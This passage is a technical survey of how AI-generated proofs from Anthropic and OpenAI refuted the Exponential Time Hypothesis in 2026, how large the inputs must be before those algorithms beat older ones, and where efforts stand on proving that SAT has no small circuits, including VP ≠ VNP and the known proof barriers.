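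In 1999 Uwe Schöning found a faster randomized method. It starts from a random assignment, picks a violated clause, flips one of the clause's three variables at random, and repeats. After 3n flips without success, it starts again. Any satisfying assignment must differ from the current one on at least one variable of the violated clause, so each flip moves closer to it with probability at least 1/3. A start that differs from it on d variables succeeds with probability about 1/2^d. Averaged over all starts, each variable contributes a factor of (1 + 1/2)/2 = 3/4, so about (4/3)^n restarts are enough.

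With k literals per clause, the same calculation gives (2 − 2/k)^n. The base is 1.33 for k = 3, 1.8 for k = 10 and 1.98 for k = 100. SETH is the conjecture that no algorithm can avoid this rise toward 2 as k grows. For 3-SAT, a family of algorithms called PPSZ, after Paturi, Pavel Pudlák, Michael Saks and Francis Zane, later lowered the base to about 1.307. For 300 variables, the 3-SAT bound fell from 2^300 for exhaustive search to 2^208 in 1985, 2^125 in 1999 and then 2^116 with PPSZ. Each step lowered the constant c in 2^(cn), but no family of algorithms brought c arbitrarily close to zero.

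ETH is about single algorithms, so strictly it implied nothing about non-uniform circuits. But the best known SAT circuits came from converting these algorithms, using Adleman's argument to replace the coin flips. Nobody had found advice that saved much more, so many theorists assumed that circuits for 3-SAT must also have size 2^(cn) for some c above zero. This stronger conjecture would have ruled out polynomial-size circuits by a wide margin.

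### The refutation

According to Anthropic's *A 2^o(n) Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026), an internal research model produced the core of the algorithm on October 16, 2026, with 14 million output tokens and no human input. An internal model at OpenAI independently refuted ETH. OpenAI's paper is dated October 17, and the company announced it on October 26. Anthropic published its own paper within a day.

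OpenAI's algorithm solves k-SAT, for any fixed k, on n variables and m clauses in time

(n+m)^O(1) · 2^O(n log log n / √log n).

The O hides constant factors, which may depend on k. The first part of the bound is a polynomial. In the second part, the exponent divided by n tends to zero as n grows, so for every c above zero the algorithm eventually takes fewer than 2^(cn) steps. This refutes ETH and therefore SETH. Anthropic proved a bound of the same form.

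Both algorithms also count the satisfying assignments, which can be hard even when it is easy to decide whether one exists. For example, 2-SAT is in P, but nobody knows a polynomial-time algorithm that counts the solutions of 2-SAT formulas.

Both companies supplied proofs in Lean, a language in which a computer checks every step. *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026), a post by Lance Fortnow on the blog Computational Complexity, notes that OpenAI's Lean proof covers a slightly weaker bound. Szeider checked that the statement in Lean expresses the intended result and that the weaker bound is still subexponential.

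People still had to understand why the proofs work. OpenAI's *Working with academic communities to build scientific understanding* calls such manuscripts "a form of raw research data" and describes how the company asked outside experts to organise the study of them. Impagliazzo and Paturi, whose hypothesis the proof refutes, are studying it with Ryan Williams. Ryan O'Donnell and Shiva Kintali posted simpler versions within days. In November, Noam Mazor and Rafael Pass followed with an 18-page proof that they call "elementary and self-contained" (quoted by John D. Cook in *An elementary refutation of ETH* (2026)).

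### How OpenAI's algorithm counts solutions

If a formula's variables formed two groups and no clause contained variables from both, one could count the solutions for each group and multiply. For 100 variables in two groups of 50, that means trying 2 × 2^50 assignments instead of 2^100. Hard formulas don't split like this. In a random 3-SAT formula near the threshold, any division of the variables into two large groups leaves many clauses with variables from both. OpenAI's algorithm alters the formula until it nearly splits, then works out how many solutions the original formula has.

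*Limits and Constants of OpenAI's Claimed ETH Refutation* (Dias and Lima, 2026) illustrates the idea with the formula (x1 or x2) and (x2 or x3). It has five satisfying assignments, four with x2 true and one with x2 false and both x1 and x3 true. The formula doesn't split, because x2 is in both clauses.

The first step is to turn the count into arithmetic, with 1 for true and 0 for false. The expression 1 − (1 − x1)(1 − x2) is 1 if the first clause is true and 0 if it is false. The second clause has a similar expression, and the product of the two is 1 if the assignment satisfies the formula and 0 otherwise. Adding up this product over all eight assignments gives the count, which is 5.

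Next, we replace x2 in the second clause, and only there, by the mixture (1 − T)x2 + T·x3. At T = 0 this changes nothing. At T = 1 the clause becomes (x3 or x3), so the formula splits into two clauses that share no variables. The first has three solutions in x1 and x2, and the second has one in x3, so the total is 3 × 1 = 3.

For other values of T the total doesn't count anything, but it is always a polynomial in T, and here it is a straight line. We can also calculate its slope at T = 1. If x3 is 1, the second clause's expression is 1 whatever T is. If x3 is 0, the expression is (1 − T)x2, which has slope −x2. Two of the assignments that satisfy the first clause have x2 = 1 and x3 = 0, so the total has slope −2. Since the line's height is 3 at T = 1, its height at T = 0 is 3 + 2 = 5, which is the right count.

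A larger formula gives a polynomial of higher degree. A polynomial of degree d is determined by its values at d + 1 points, or at fewer points if one also knows its derivatives there. The algorithm therefore needs several values of T at which the altered formula splits into small groups.

The algorithm lets clauses depend on other groups through a few summaries, such as the number of true variables in a group, because it cannot remove every link between the groups at once. The groups are independent once the summary values are fixed, so the algorithm goes through every combination of values and counts each group separately.

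The total work consists of trying all assignments within a group, going through the summary values, and computing the derivatives. Smaller groups leave fewer assignments to try but require more summaries, and using fewer values of T requires more derivatives. OpenAI's construction keeps all three parts subexponential with on the order of √log n/(log log n)² groups. Since this number grows without limit, each group contains a shrinking fraction of the variables.

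But it grows extremely slowly. If we use base-2 logarithms and ignore constants, the expression reaches one group at n = 2^65,536 and two groups at about n = 2^524,288.

The construction also needs formulas in which each variable occurs at most three times. To produce them, the algorithm first uses sparsification, a technique that Impagliazzo and Paturi developed with Zane. Suppose 50 clauses have the form (a or b or x1), (a or b or x2) and so on. The algorithm splits the formula into one where a or b is true, so the single clause (a or b) replaces all 50, and one where both are false, so x1 to x50 must all be true. Repeating this produces many formulas, each with few clauses, whose numbers of satisfying assignments can be added up. The algorithm then replaces each variable that still occurs s times with s copies and adds a circle of clauses that force the copies to be equal. Each copy occurs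 twice in the circle and once in an original clause.

This method gives a slightly weaker bound than the one above. OpenAI proves the stronger bound in an appendix by combining small tables of numbers along a network.

Anthropic's algorithm also works with tables, as Majdoddin (2026) explains in *Lowered crossover points of Anthropic's subexponential 3-SAT algorithm*. It writes the count as a sum over K tables, every two of which share a string of bits. It then rewrites the condition that the shared strings agree as a sum of simpler terms, some with minus signs. Each term lets it merge groups of tables quickly, and it repeats the process on the merged tables. Every level of this recursion squares K and divides the exponent per bit by √2. Since squaring K doubles log K, the exponent falls in proportion to 1/√log K, which gives the √log n in the running time.

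Neither algorithm builds a resolution proof. Vašek Chvátal and Endre Szemerédi proved in 1988 that unsatisfiable random 3-SAT formulas almost always need resolution proofs of length exponential in n, so plain CDCL takes exponential time on them. For large enough n, the new algorithms must be faster than plain CDCL on these formulas.

### How large n has to be

The exponent n log log n/√log n is easy to calculate if we set the hidden constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms. OpenAI's paper uses natural logarithms, but for large n the choice of base affects only the hidden constant.

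| Number of variables n | log log n | √log n | Exponent |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2^16 | 4 | 4 | n |
| 2^64 | 6 | 8 | 0.75n |
| 2^256 | 8 | 16 | 0.5n |
| 2^560 | 9.1 | 23.7 | 0.39n |
| 2^20,500 | 14.3 | 143 | 0.1n |

So at 65,536 variables the bound is no better than exhaustive search, and it matches the older PPSZ algorithms only at about 2^560 variables, far more than the number of atoms in the observable universe (about 2^266).

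The real constant is much larger than 1. Dias and Lima calculate that, with natural logarithms, the bound falls below 2^n only beyond about 10^32 variables if the constant is 2, 10^126 if it is 3, and 10^3,517 if it is 10. They also trace the constants through OpenAI's appendix and find that, for formulas with a bounded number of clauses per variable, the running time the proof guarantees stays above 2^n unless n + m exceeds about 2^(10^9).

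The algorithm is just an exhaustive search on formulas below a certain size, so a pessimistic guarantee does not explain its slowness there. Szeider puts this threshold at 2^131,071 variables and clauses for the version in the appendix, and at 2^(10^10) variables for the version in the main text. On any formula that a computer could store, both versions are therefore slower than Monien and Speckenmeyer's algorithm of 1985.

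Majdoddin compares Anthropic's algorithm with the best older algorithms instead of exhaustive search. He estimates that its bound beats theirs on general 3-SAT only beyond 2^(2.2×10^12) variables, and his own improvements lower this threshold to 2^(8.6×10^9). On formulas with as many clauses as variables, where counting is easier, he lowers the threshold from 2^33,858 clauses to about 2^420. He also proves, in a simplified cost model, that no algorithm with the same recursive pattern can beat the older ones on general 3-SAT below about 2^6,000 variables, whatever its constants.

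Recht (2026), in *Galactus the Devourer*, calls such methods "galactic algorithms" and sees them as a sign of a field that has lost touch with computing. The threshold he quotes for OpenAI's algorithm, 10^(10^25) variables, came from ChatGPT and is far larger than Szeider's. Dias and Lima find that one inequality in the proof starts to hold near this size, but the algorithm stops searching exhaustively at a different size.

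Fortnow predicted on the blog Computational Complexity that the algorithm will never beat CDCL. These calculations are consistent with his prediction, because the new algorithms are faster than CDCL only on formulas too large to write down.

### From running time to circuit size

Converting a program into circuits adds only a logarithmic factor to the size, and a 3-SAT formula on n variables has at most about 4n³/3 different clauses. Both that factor and the polynomial factor in the running time are therefore negligible next to the exponential one. Circuits of size 2^O(n log log n/√log n) can decide 3-SAT, and so can neural networks of that size. This means that exponential size is not necessary and that the circuit version of ETH is also false.

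As far as anyone has proved, the smallest SAT circuits could have any size from polynomial up to this new bound. That range is still enormous. For n = 2^256, the bound with a constant of 1 is 2^(2^255), while a circuit of size n^100 has 2^25,600 gates.

The saving also applies only to some problems. *The Exponential Time Refutation* points out that travelling salesman and subset sum gain nothing, because translating them into 3-SAT adds too many variables. *Monotone Local Search with Sample-Dependent Running Times* (2026) gives a similar example, in which a solution must be a connected set of nodes in a graph. A natural formula for connectedness has about n log n variables for n nodes. With that many variables, the bound has an exponent of about n · √(log n) · log log n, so the algorithm could be slower than trying all 2^n sets. Independent set and vertex cover do get subexponential algorithms,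 because their translations are compact enough.

Even for SAT itself, the bound applies only when clauses have limited length. If clauses can contain any number of literals, every algorithm may still take about 2^n steps, according to *ETH is Dead, Long Live SH* (Brunner, Demaine and colleagues, 2026). Splitting the long clauses adds variables, so the running time depends on the formula's total length L instead of n.

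Brunner and colleagues propose replacing ETH with the Satisfiability Hypothesis, which Richard Stearns and Harry Hunt conjectured in 1990. It states that for every ε above zero, no algorithm solves SAT in 2^(L^(1−ε)) steps. The new algorithms do not refute it, because they divide the exponent by a factor that grows more slowly than any fixed power of n. At 2^20,500 variables, that factor would be 10 if the constant were 1, whereas an algorithm that took 2^(n^0.99) steps would divide the exponent by 2^205.

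Theorists had used ETH to derive lower bounds for hundreds of other problems. ETH's refutation in October removed the support for these bounds, but they may still be true. Brunner and colleagues show that many of them follow from the Satisfiability Hypothesis, with slightly smaller exponents. They also list weaker assumptions to use if that hypothesis fails too. One is that SAT takes 2^(L^β) steps for some smaller β above zero. A still weaker one is that SAT has no algorithm with a running time such as L^(log L). All of these assumptions are stronger than P ≠ NP.

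### Polynomial size after the refutation

The refutation should make one somewhat less confident that SAT lacks polynomial-size circuits. Suppose someone thought the circuit version of ETH was 80 percent likely to be true and polynomial-size SAT circuits were 3 percent likely to exist. Such circuits can exist only if the circuit version of ETH is false, so the 3 percent is part of the 20 percent chance that it is false. If all one learns is that this version is false, the probability that the circuits exist rises to 3/20, or 15 percent.

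People who had doubted ETH need to revise their beliefs less. Scott Aaronson, for instance, lowered his confidence in P ≠ NP only from 97 to 95 percent (Aaronson, 2026, *I've been drinking wine in my kitchen*).

A second reason for doubt is that the Exponential Time Hypothesis and the belief that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits rested partly on the same kind of evidence, which was that experts had searched and failed. In decades of work on SAT algorithms, they had only lowered the constant in 2^(cn). Many took this as a sign that no fundamentally better algorithm existed, and they were wrong. The failure to find polynomial-size circuits therefore carries less weight now. The new algorithms also work on formulas whose clauses connect the variables so densely that the formulas don't split into parts, which had looked like a basic obstacle.

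The simple calculation with 80 and 3 percent, however, leaves out how narrowly ETH failed. The new algorithms save almost the least that could refute it, whereas polynomial-size circuits for SAT would make much larger savings possible. A running time of 2^√n would have been more surprising, and even that is far from polynomial.

The main arguments against polynomial size also don't depend on ETH. Karp and Lipton's proof applies only to SAT circuits of polynomial size, so the new circuits don't imply that the polynomial hierarchy collapses. They don't threaten encryption either, because a formula for recovering a 128-bit key from a modern cipher has thousands of variables. Even with a hidden constant of 1, the new bound is then far above the 2^128 steps it takes to try every key.

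The refutation also gives no evidence that advice is powerful. The algorithms are uniform, and the new circuits are just one program written out for each input length. They are therefore not a new example of networks with separate weights for each length doing much better than any single algorithm.

It is less clear how much faster algorithms of this kind can get. Dias and Lima prove that the simplest form of OpenAI's method, in their cost model, takes at least 2^(c√n) steps on random 3-SAT formulas with more than three clauses per variable, for some c above zero, so even a perfected version of it could not run in polynomial time. Their proof does not cover OpenAI's stronger methods, including the one that gives the main bound. Majdoddin shows that a large class of algorithms like Anthropic's cannot run in time 2^(n^(1−ε)) for any fixed ε above zero. He identifies one way around this limit,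 which is to find terms that link three or more groups of tables in a single merge, but no known construction has such terms.

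## Attempts to prove that SAT has no small circuits, up to December 2026

A limit on one family of algorithms does not rule out the others. Proving that the answer is no requires showing that SAT has no polynomial-size circuits. Theorists have known since 1949 that almost all Boolean functions need exponentially large circuits, but nobody has proved that SAT is one of these functions.

### Counting circuits

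Claude Shannon's 1949 proof compares the number of functions with the number of small circuits. The table of a function that turns 20 bits into one has 2^20, or 1,048,576, rows, each with an output of 0 or 1, so there are 2^1,048,576 such functions.

A circuit with at most 26,214 gates, each combining two earlier values, can be described in 891,276 bits, or 34 bits per gate. Four bits specify which of the 16 possible operations the gate performs, and 15 bits specify the source of each of its two inputs, because 2^15 exceeds the number of gates and circuit inputs together. So there are at most 2^891,276 such circuits. There are 2^1,048,576 functions from 20 bits to one bit, so at most one in 2^157,300 of them has such a circuit. The number 26,214 is 2^n/(2n) for n = 20, rounded down, and the same calculation works for larger n.

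The count doesn't show whether any particular function is hard, and SAT is not a typical function, since typical ones are not in NP. One can define a hard function as the first table in alphabetical order that needs more than 2^n/(2n) gates, but the obvious way to find that table is to try all the smaller circuits. *A Little Derandomization Goes a Long Way* (2026) shows, under two unproved assumptions, that a machine that guesses could compute this function in time 2^O(n) at infinitely many input lengths. That is still far more time than such a machine needs for SAT.

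### General circuits: a few gates per input

Until November 2026, the lower bounds on general circuits were tiny for functions that a polynomial-time program can compute. *Short Point Lists for CNFs and Stronger Constant-Depth Circuit Hardness* (Li and Zhong, 2026) gives the record as 3.1n gates for n input bits, proved by Li and Yang in 2022, and mentions a preprint by Mishra and Santhanam that reaches 3.5n. A later version of that preprint seems to reach 4n, the figure for which *A (17/7-o(1))n Circuit Lower Bound for Binary-Encoded 3-SAT* (2026) cites it. Wolfgang Paul proved a bound of 2.5n in 1977, so the improvement over about fifty years was roughly 1.5n.

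Those records are for specially chosen functions. For 3-SAT, the 2026 paper's lower bound is 17/7 (about 2.43) gates per input bit. Ignoring lower-order terms, a circuit that decides 5,000-bit formulas would need at least roughly 12,000 gates. Any neural network of practical size is much larger than that.

The main method for proving such bounds is gate elimination. Suppose an input x feeds the gate "x and y". Setting x to 0 makes the gate constant, and setting it to 1 makes the gate a copy of y, so either way we can delete it. If we can fix the n inputs one after another and delete at least three gates each time, the original circuit had at least about 3n gates. The hard part is showing that the function stays complicated enough after each step for the next one to work. According to *A Variant of the VC-dimension with Applications to Depth-3 Circuits* (2021), such arguments cannot prove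 a lower bound of 5n.

Restricting the depth of these circuits to about log n had not led to a better lower bound either. *Circuit Depth Reductions* (2018) reports that the best bound for them was (3 + 1/86)n, the same as for general circuits at the time.

### Constant depth without threshold gates

Theorists have had more success with AC0, whose circuits have constant depth and use AND and OR gates with any number of inputs. Several proofs from the 1980s show that AC0 circuits of polynomial size cannot compute parity, and therefore cannot decide SAT. Johan Håstad proved that a depth-d circuit computing the parity of n bits must have size at least 2^(c·n^(1/(d−1))), where c is a constant that may depend on d. Ignoring c, the exponent for a million input bits falls from 1,000 at depth three to 10 at depth seven.

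Håstad's proof fixes most of the inputs at random. An AND of many bits then almost certainly receives a 0, which makes its output 0, so the gates that survive have few unfixed inputs. One can then usually rewrite an OR of small ANDs as an AND of small ORs, which lets two neighbouring layers merge. Repeating these steps removes one layer each time. Eventually, fixing a few more inputs makes the whole circuit constant, while the parity of the remaining inputs still changes whenever one of them changes, so the circuit does not compute parity.

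*Formalizing PARITY Circuit Lower Bounds in Lean* (2026) states a version of the PARITY lower bound with explicit constants, which show that such a theorem may imply little for a given input length. For circuits with three layers, the bound reaches 2^100 gates only when the input has about 330 billion bits, and for a million bits it is one gate. Proofs with better constants exist, but they too describe how the required number of gates grows with input length.

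Håstad's exponent remained the best for decades. In October 2026 OpenAI found a function in P that needs depth-three circuits of more than 2^(c√n) gates for every constant c. Within days Chukhin improved the bound, and Li and Zhong raised it to 2^(c√(n log n)) for some constant c. Leslie Valiant had shown in the 1970s that if a function needs depth-three circuits with an exponent that grows faster than n/log log n, it has no circuits of linear size and logarithmic depth. For about a million inputs, ignoring constants, Håstad's exponent is 1,024, Li and Zhong's is about 4,600, and the threshold in Valiant's result is about 240,000.

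### Williams's theorem on ACC0

ACC0 circuits also have constant depth, but besides AND and OR gates they can use gates that test whether the number of ones among their inputs is divisible by some fixed m. Ryan Williams proved that polynomial-size ACC0 circuits cannot solve every problem in NEXP, the class of problems whose yes-answers have exponentially long certificates that a program can check in exponential time.

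*New Algorithms and Lower Bounds for Circuits With Linear Threshold Gates* (Williams, 2018) extends the result to circuits with a bottom layer of threshold gates. Both proofs use a satisfiability algorithm to derive a lower bound. If all of NEXP had small circuits of this type, a small circuit could describe an exponentially long certificate by outputting its ith bit on input i. A nondeterministic machine could guess that circuit and build a second one that checks the certificate at any chosen place. The certificate is valid if no input makes the second circuit report an error, and checking this is a satisfiability problem. Williams's algorithm solves it slightly faster than trying every input, so the machine would solve every NEXP problem faster than the nondeterministic time hierarchy theorem allows.

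NEXP contains problems much harder than SAT, so SAT might still have small ACC0 circuits. As of 2018, nobody had even ruled out that all of NEXP lies in P/poly, the class of problems that unrestricted circuits of polynomial size can decide. Williams calls that possibility "obviously absurd".

### Shallow neural networks

Threshold circuits are the circuits closest to neural networks, but proofs that they need more than polynomial size cover only circuits with very few layers. András Hajnal and colleagues proved that a threshold circuit with one hidden layer and small whole-number weights needs exponentially many gates to decide whether x1y1 + x2y2 + ... + xnyn is odd, where the x's and y's are bits.

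This also rules out such networks for SAT, because the problem translates easily into 3-SAT. For each i, a one-literal clause sets a variable ai to xi, and another sets bi to yi. The other clauses are the same for every input. They define ci as "ai and bi" and pass the parity of the c's along a chain of variables, as in the translation of parity. Each bit of the formula is then a constant, an input bit or its negation, so a network for SAT could solve the original problem without extra gates.

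Later work allowed large weights in one of the two layers. In 2018 it was still open whether polynomial-size networks with one hidden layer can decide every problem in NEXP if both layers may have exponentially large weights. For two hidden layers, the question was open even with small weights.

Those gaps were still open in mid-2026. In *Depth Lower Bounds for ReLU Networks with Binary Inputs*, Krishnan and Mossel (2026) list superpolynomial bounds for TC0 as a central open problem, and say that strong bounds are missing even at depth three. As far as the published lists show, the autumn's results did not close the gaps either. *OpenAI Math Collection* (2026), Lance Fortnow's selection of OpenAI's October releases, includes the result on depth-three AND/OR circuits but no title about TC0. No known theorem rules out that constant-depth threshold circuits of polynomial size decide SAT, so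 nobody has proved that SAT needs a deep network, let alone one of more than polynomial size.

Krishnan and Mossel prove a strong bound for ReLU networks, but only for those that output exact real numbers. Their function assigns a different prime to each input bit and outputs the square root of the product of the primes whose bits are 1. For the input 1, 0, 1 and the primes 2, 3 and 5, the output is √10. In a ReLU network, each path from the input to the output contributes either zero or the product of the weights along it, which is fixed. A network with d layers of width w has about w^d paths, so every output is a sum of numbers drawn from the same set of about w^d. None of the function's 2^n square roots is a sum of rational multiples of the others, so producing them all requires w^d to be at least about 2^n. With 300 inputs and ten layers, the width would have to be around a billion.

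The argument depends on exact irrational outputs. Constant-depth threshold circuits can compute the same outputs rounded to polynomially many digits. Krishnan and Mossel also show that a similar depth bound for yes/no outputs, with weights of polynomially many digits, would be a new lower bound for threshold circuits. Their theorem is therefore not evidence that SAT is hard for shallow networks.

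### Relativization

Three theorems partly explain this failure by showing that broad classes of proof cannot work. *Structural Complexity of One-Factor Sparse Portfolio Selection* (2026) credits them to Baker, Gill and Solovay (1975), Razborov and Rudich (1997), and Aaronson and Wigderson (2009).

The 1975 theorem shows that P = NP if every program can consult a certain oracle, and that P ≠ NP if every program can consult a different one. The first oracle solves any problem solvable with polynomial memory, so a polynomial-time program can pass it any NP question. The second oracle accepts, for each length n, either one secret string of n bits or none. Whether there is a secret string is an NP question, since the string itself is a certificate. But a program that cannot guess may have to try all 2^n strings, and one can choose the secret strings so that every polynomial-time program fails.

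A proof relativizes if it remains valid no matter which oracle we add. Such a proof would have to give the same answer for both oracles, so it cannot settle P versus NP (Gasarch, 2026, *AI, Math, the document-drop. Non-Tech Thoughts*). Diagonalization usually relativizes. It goes through a list of all programs of some kind and builds a problem that each of them gets wrong on at least one input. Theorists use it to prove that programs can solve more problems when given more time.

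### Natural proofs

Arguments about the inside of a circuit, such as Håstad's, can avoid the oracle problem, but Alexander Razborov and Steven Rudich found that most of them have another weakness. Each relies on a property that SAT would have and that no function with small circuits has. Razborov and Rudich call such a proof natural if a noticeable fraction of all functions have the property and a program can test for it in time polynomial in the size of the function's table. Håstad's proof is natural because random functions, like parity, don't become constant when one fixes most of their inputs, and a program can check this from the table in polynomial time.

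Natural proofs conflict with cryptography. A pseudorandom function has a small circuit that depends on a secret key, but an attacker who can query its values cannot tell it from a random function. A natural property would let the attacker tell them apart.

1. We write out the function's table, which has 2^n rows, and run the test. This takes 2^(cn) steps for some constant c.
2. If the function is random, it passes with noticeable probability, because many functions have the property.
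3. If it is pseudorandom, it always fails, because it has a small circuit.
4. So the test distinguishes the two, which an attacker is supposed to be unable to do.

The test would break the function in 2^(cn) steps, which is too fast if the key is much longer than n. Suppose that breaking a key of k bits takes 2^(k^0.1) steps. Breaking a key of n^20 bits then takes 2^(n²) steps, far more than 2^(cn), and the circuit still has polynomial size. So if pseudorandom functions this strong exist, no natural proof can show that SAT lies outside P/poly.

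Moni Naor and Omer Reingold built a candidate pseudorandom function in TC0, so natural proofs probably cannot give superpolynomial bounds even for constant-depth threshold circuits. The assumption that encryption is secure is one of the main reasons to believe that SAT has no small circuits, but it also rules out a large class of possible proofs.

Shannon's argument suggests that a proof might do without a quick test for the property it uses. Almost all functions need large circuits, but nobody knows how to test for this quickly. A proof could instead use a rare property. Williams has shown that proving NEXP is not in P/poly is equivalent to finding a property that excludes small circuits and can be tested for quickly with a little advice, but need not be common. His ACC0 theorem may have escaped the barrier, or the barrier may not apply to ACC0 circuits, if they are too weak to compute pseudorandom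 functions.

### Algebrization

Around 1990, theorists found proofs that don't relativize. These proofs turn formulas into polynomials, as OpenAI's counting algorithm does, and a polynomial also has values at numbers other than 0 and 1. An ordinary oracle answers questions only about strings of zeros and ones, so it gives no values at other numbers.

Scott Aaronson and Avi Wigderson repaired the oracle argument by allowing oracles that also give the values of such polynomials at other numbers. The arithmetic proofs remain valid with these stronger oracles. But P = NP with some of them and P ≠ NP with others, so combining the arithmetic with diagonalization in the usual way can't settle whether P = NP.

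The barriers explain why progress had been so slow, but none of them shows that a proof is impossible. According to 凤凰网's *OpenAI破译数论百年悬案，揭开P≠NP重大线索！千禧年神题逼近了* (2026), Fortnow saw no workable approach to P versus NP in June 2026. He advised people to start by proving that SAT has no quadratic-time algorithm, and predicted that they would fail at that too.

### Faster counting gives a lower bound

The algorithms that refuted ETH also led to a new circuit lower bound, through the same method as Williams's theorem. OpenAI proved that some problem in E^NP needs more than c·m√log m gates for infinitely many input lengths m, where c is a positive constant. E^NP contains the problems that a program can solve in time 2^O(m) with a SAT oracle.

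The proof starts with a problem that a machine that guesses can solve in 2^n steps but not in 2^(n/2). The machine's run can be written as an exponentially long 3-SAT formula, and a small circuit can output any clause of the formula given the clause's number. Finding the ith bit of the formula's first satisfying assignment is a problem in E^NP. If this problem had small circuits, a machine could guess one and use three copies of it to look up the values of a clause's three literals. The new algorithm could then count the clauses that the assignment violates, and a count of zero would confirm that the formula is satisfiable. This would solve the original problem in fewer than 2^(n/2) steps, which contradicts the choice of that problem.

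The algorithm divides the exponent by only about √log n, so it can handle circuits √log n times larger than an exhaustive count could, and the lower bound exceeds a linear one by the same factor. *Circuit Lower Bounds for Extended Gate Bases from Subexponential Counting* (Wu and Wang, 2026) extends the result to circuits whose AND and OR gates take any number of inputs, with a slightly weaker bound of m√log m/log log m. The hard problem is still in E^NP rather than NP, so neither bound applies to SAT.

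### VP ≠ VNP

On November 23, 2026, Anthropic published a proof of Valiant's 1979 conjecture that VP ≠ VNP, and OpenAI published another about four hours later. Both came with proofs in Lean. The conjecture is an algebraic relative of P ≠ NP that concerns circuits that add and multiply numbers instead of combining bits.

The hard function is the permanent of a square matrix. For a matrix with rows (a, b) and (c, d), the determinant is ad − bc and the permanent is ad + bc. In general, both have one term for each way to choose one entry from every row without using a column twice, but the permanent adds all the terms, while the determinant subtracts half of them. For a 30 × 30 matrix, each has about 2.7 × 10^32 terms. The determinant still has circuits of polynomial size because the signs allow shortcuts, but the theorem implies that the permanent has no such circuits.

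VP is the class of polynomials of moderate degree that have polynomial-size algebraic circuits. VNP contains the polynomials formed by summing a polynomial in VP over all 0/1 settings of some of its variables. Valiant showed that the permanent is as hard as any polynomial in VNP, except in number systems where 1 + 1 = 0, because minus signs make no difference there.

Anthropic proved that the permanent of an n × n matrix needs circuits of size 2^Ω((log n)^(4/3)), where Ω hides a positive constant factor. OpenAI's bound has 5/4 in place of 4/3. With the constant set to 1 and base-2 logarithms, Anthropic's bound equals n^((log n)^(1/3)). The exponent grows without limit, so the bound eventually exceeds every polynomial, but the exponent reaches 10 only at n = 2^1,000. The best known circuits have size about 2^n, as Aaronson notes, so the true minimum may be far higher. In October, OpenAI had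 announced a cubic lower bound for the related question of how large a determinant must be to express the permanent. The November theorem raised that bound above every polynomial too.

In the blog post *VP ≠ VNP* (Fortnow and Gasarch, 2026), Fortnow explains that Anthropic's proof splits into two cases. A rank argument handles one of them. Such an argument turns each polynomial into a matrix of numbers and shows that a small circuit gives a matrix of low rank, while the hard polynomial gives one of high rank. Diagonalization handles the other case. Aaronson thinks diagonalization lets the proofs avoid the natural-proofs barrier, because it constructs one particular hard object and doesn't rely on a property that most functions share. He says he can't yet explain how they avoid an algebraic version of the relativization barrier.

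The theorem doesn't carry over to Boolean circuits, and Fortnow gives several reasons. Its direct Boolean counterpart would state that circuits of polynomial size and depth of order (log n)² cannot count the solutions of NP problems, as opposed to deciding whether one exists. That claim is weaker than NP not being in P/poly, but VP ≠ VNP doesn't imply even this weaker claim.

The main difficulty is that algebraic circuits may be much weaker than Boolean ones. An algebraic circuit must compute the permanent as a polynomial, so it has to be right for all numbers. A Boolean circuit only has to be right on bits, and it can manipulate digits in ways that addition and multiplication cannot. For example, x² − x is not the zero polynomial, but it equals zero on the inputs 0 and 1. Fortnow notes that deciding whether a simple Boolean circuit ever outputs 1 is NP-complete, whereas one can test whether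 an algebraic circuit in VP computes something other than zero by evaluating it on random numbers. This works because a nonzero polynomial of moderate degree is rarely zero at a random point.

The theorem is still relevant to SAT because Peter Bürgisser proved in 2000 that if VP equalled VNP for ordinary numbers and the generalised Riemann hypothesis were true, NP would be in P/poly. Anthropic had proved that hypothesis earlier in November, according to Aaronson. So if Valiant's conjecture had been false, polynomial-size networks could have decided SAT. The proofs ruled out this route to small networks for SAT, but they don't show that SAT is hard. Varun Kanade of Oxford told New Scientist that P versus NP still needs new mathematical methods, as 张 (2026) reports in *两大AI公司同日公布“VP≠VNP”问题证明*.

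### Element distinctness

A day after the first VP ≠ VNP proofs, OpenAI posted a 111-page paper on the time it takes to multiply matrices. Its second section also implies a lower bound for ordinary Boolean circuits, as Or Zamir of Tel Aviv University and Ryan Williams noticed. New Scientist reported this on December 4, and *OpenAI's AI Quietly Solved a 1970s Maths Problem* (Faisal, 2026) summarises the report. Zamir called OpenAI's paper "poorly written, long and obfuscated" but was confident that the bound is correct.

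Element distinctness is the problem of deciding whether all items in a list are different. OpenAI's paper proves its lower bound for this problem on tensor networks, which are small tables of numbers joined by wires. The value of such a network is a sum over all possible settings of the wires. Go Check Yourself's *GCY's audit of OpenAI's ω = 9/4 & element distinctness circuit bridge* (2026) proves in Lean that a Boolean circuit with n inputs and s gates can be converted into a tensor network with at most n + 3s + 2 tables. A lower bound for networks therefore gives one for circuits.

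A list of 2^w words with 2w bits each has N = 2w·2^w bits in total. The audit shows that for large w, the circuit needs more than (N·w^η − 3N)/4 gates, for some constant η > 0. Since w is close to log N, this bound grows like N(log N)^η, which is faster than linear. But the proof doesn't give a value for η. If η were 0.1, the bound would be positive only for lists of more than 2^59,049 words.

Faisal's claim that this is the first superlinear bound for a non-trivial problem is too broad. OpenAI's bound for E^NP is also superlinear, and Kannan's theorem of 1982 gives much larger bounds for problems in Σ2. The new bound differs in that it applies to element distinctness, an everyday problem in P. The best lower bound for such problems had been a few gates per input since the 1970s.

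The bound is still very far from what SAT would require, as the table shows. The table compares n√log n, the form of the E^NP bound, with the form of Anthropic's bound for the permanent, taking all hidden constants to be 1. For element distinctness, √log n would become (log n)^η.

| n | Slightly more than linear: n√log n | More than any polynomial: 2^((log n)^(4/3)) |
|---|---|---|
| 2^8 | 2.8n | n^2 |
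| 2^64 | 8n | n^4 |
| 2^1,000 | 32n | n^10 |
| 2^1,000,000 | 1,000n | n^100 |

To show that SAT is outside P/poly, a lower bound for Boolean circuits has to grow faster than any polynomial, as in the last column. Element distinctness cannot provide such a bound, because a circuit can solve it by sorting the list and comparing neighbours. This takes on the order of N(log N)² gates, so the bound cannot rise much further.

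The new bound doesn't transfer to SAT in any obvious way either. One can translate a list into a formula that is satisfiable exactly when two items are equal. The formula needs at least one clause for each bit of the list, and naming the variable in each clause takes about log N bits, so the formula's length is at least about N log N. The bound of N(log N)^η gates is therefore less than one gate per bit of the formula, unless η is greater than 1.

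### What theorists expect

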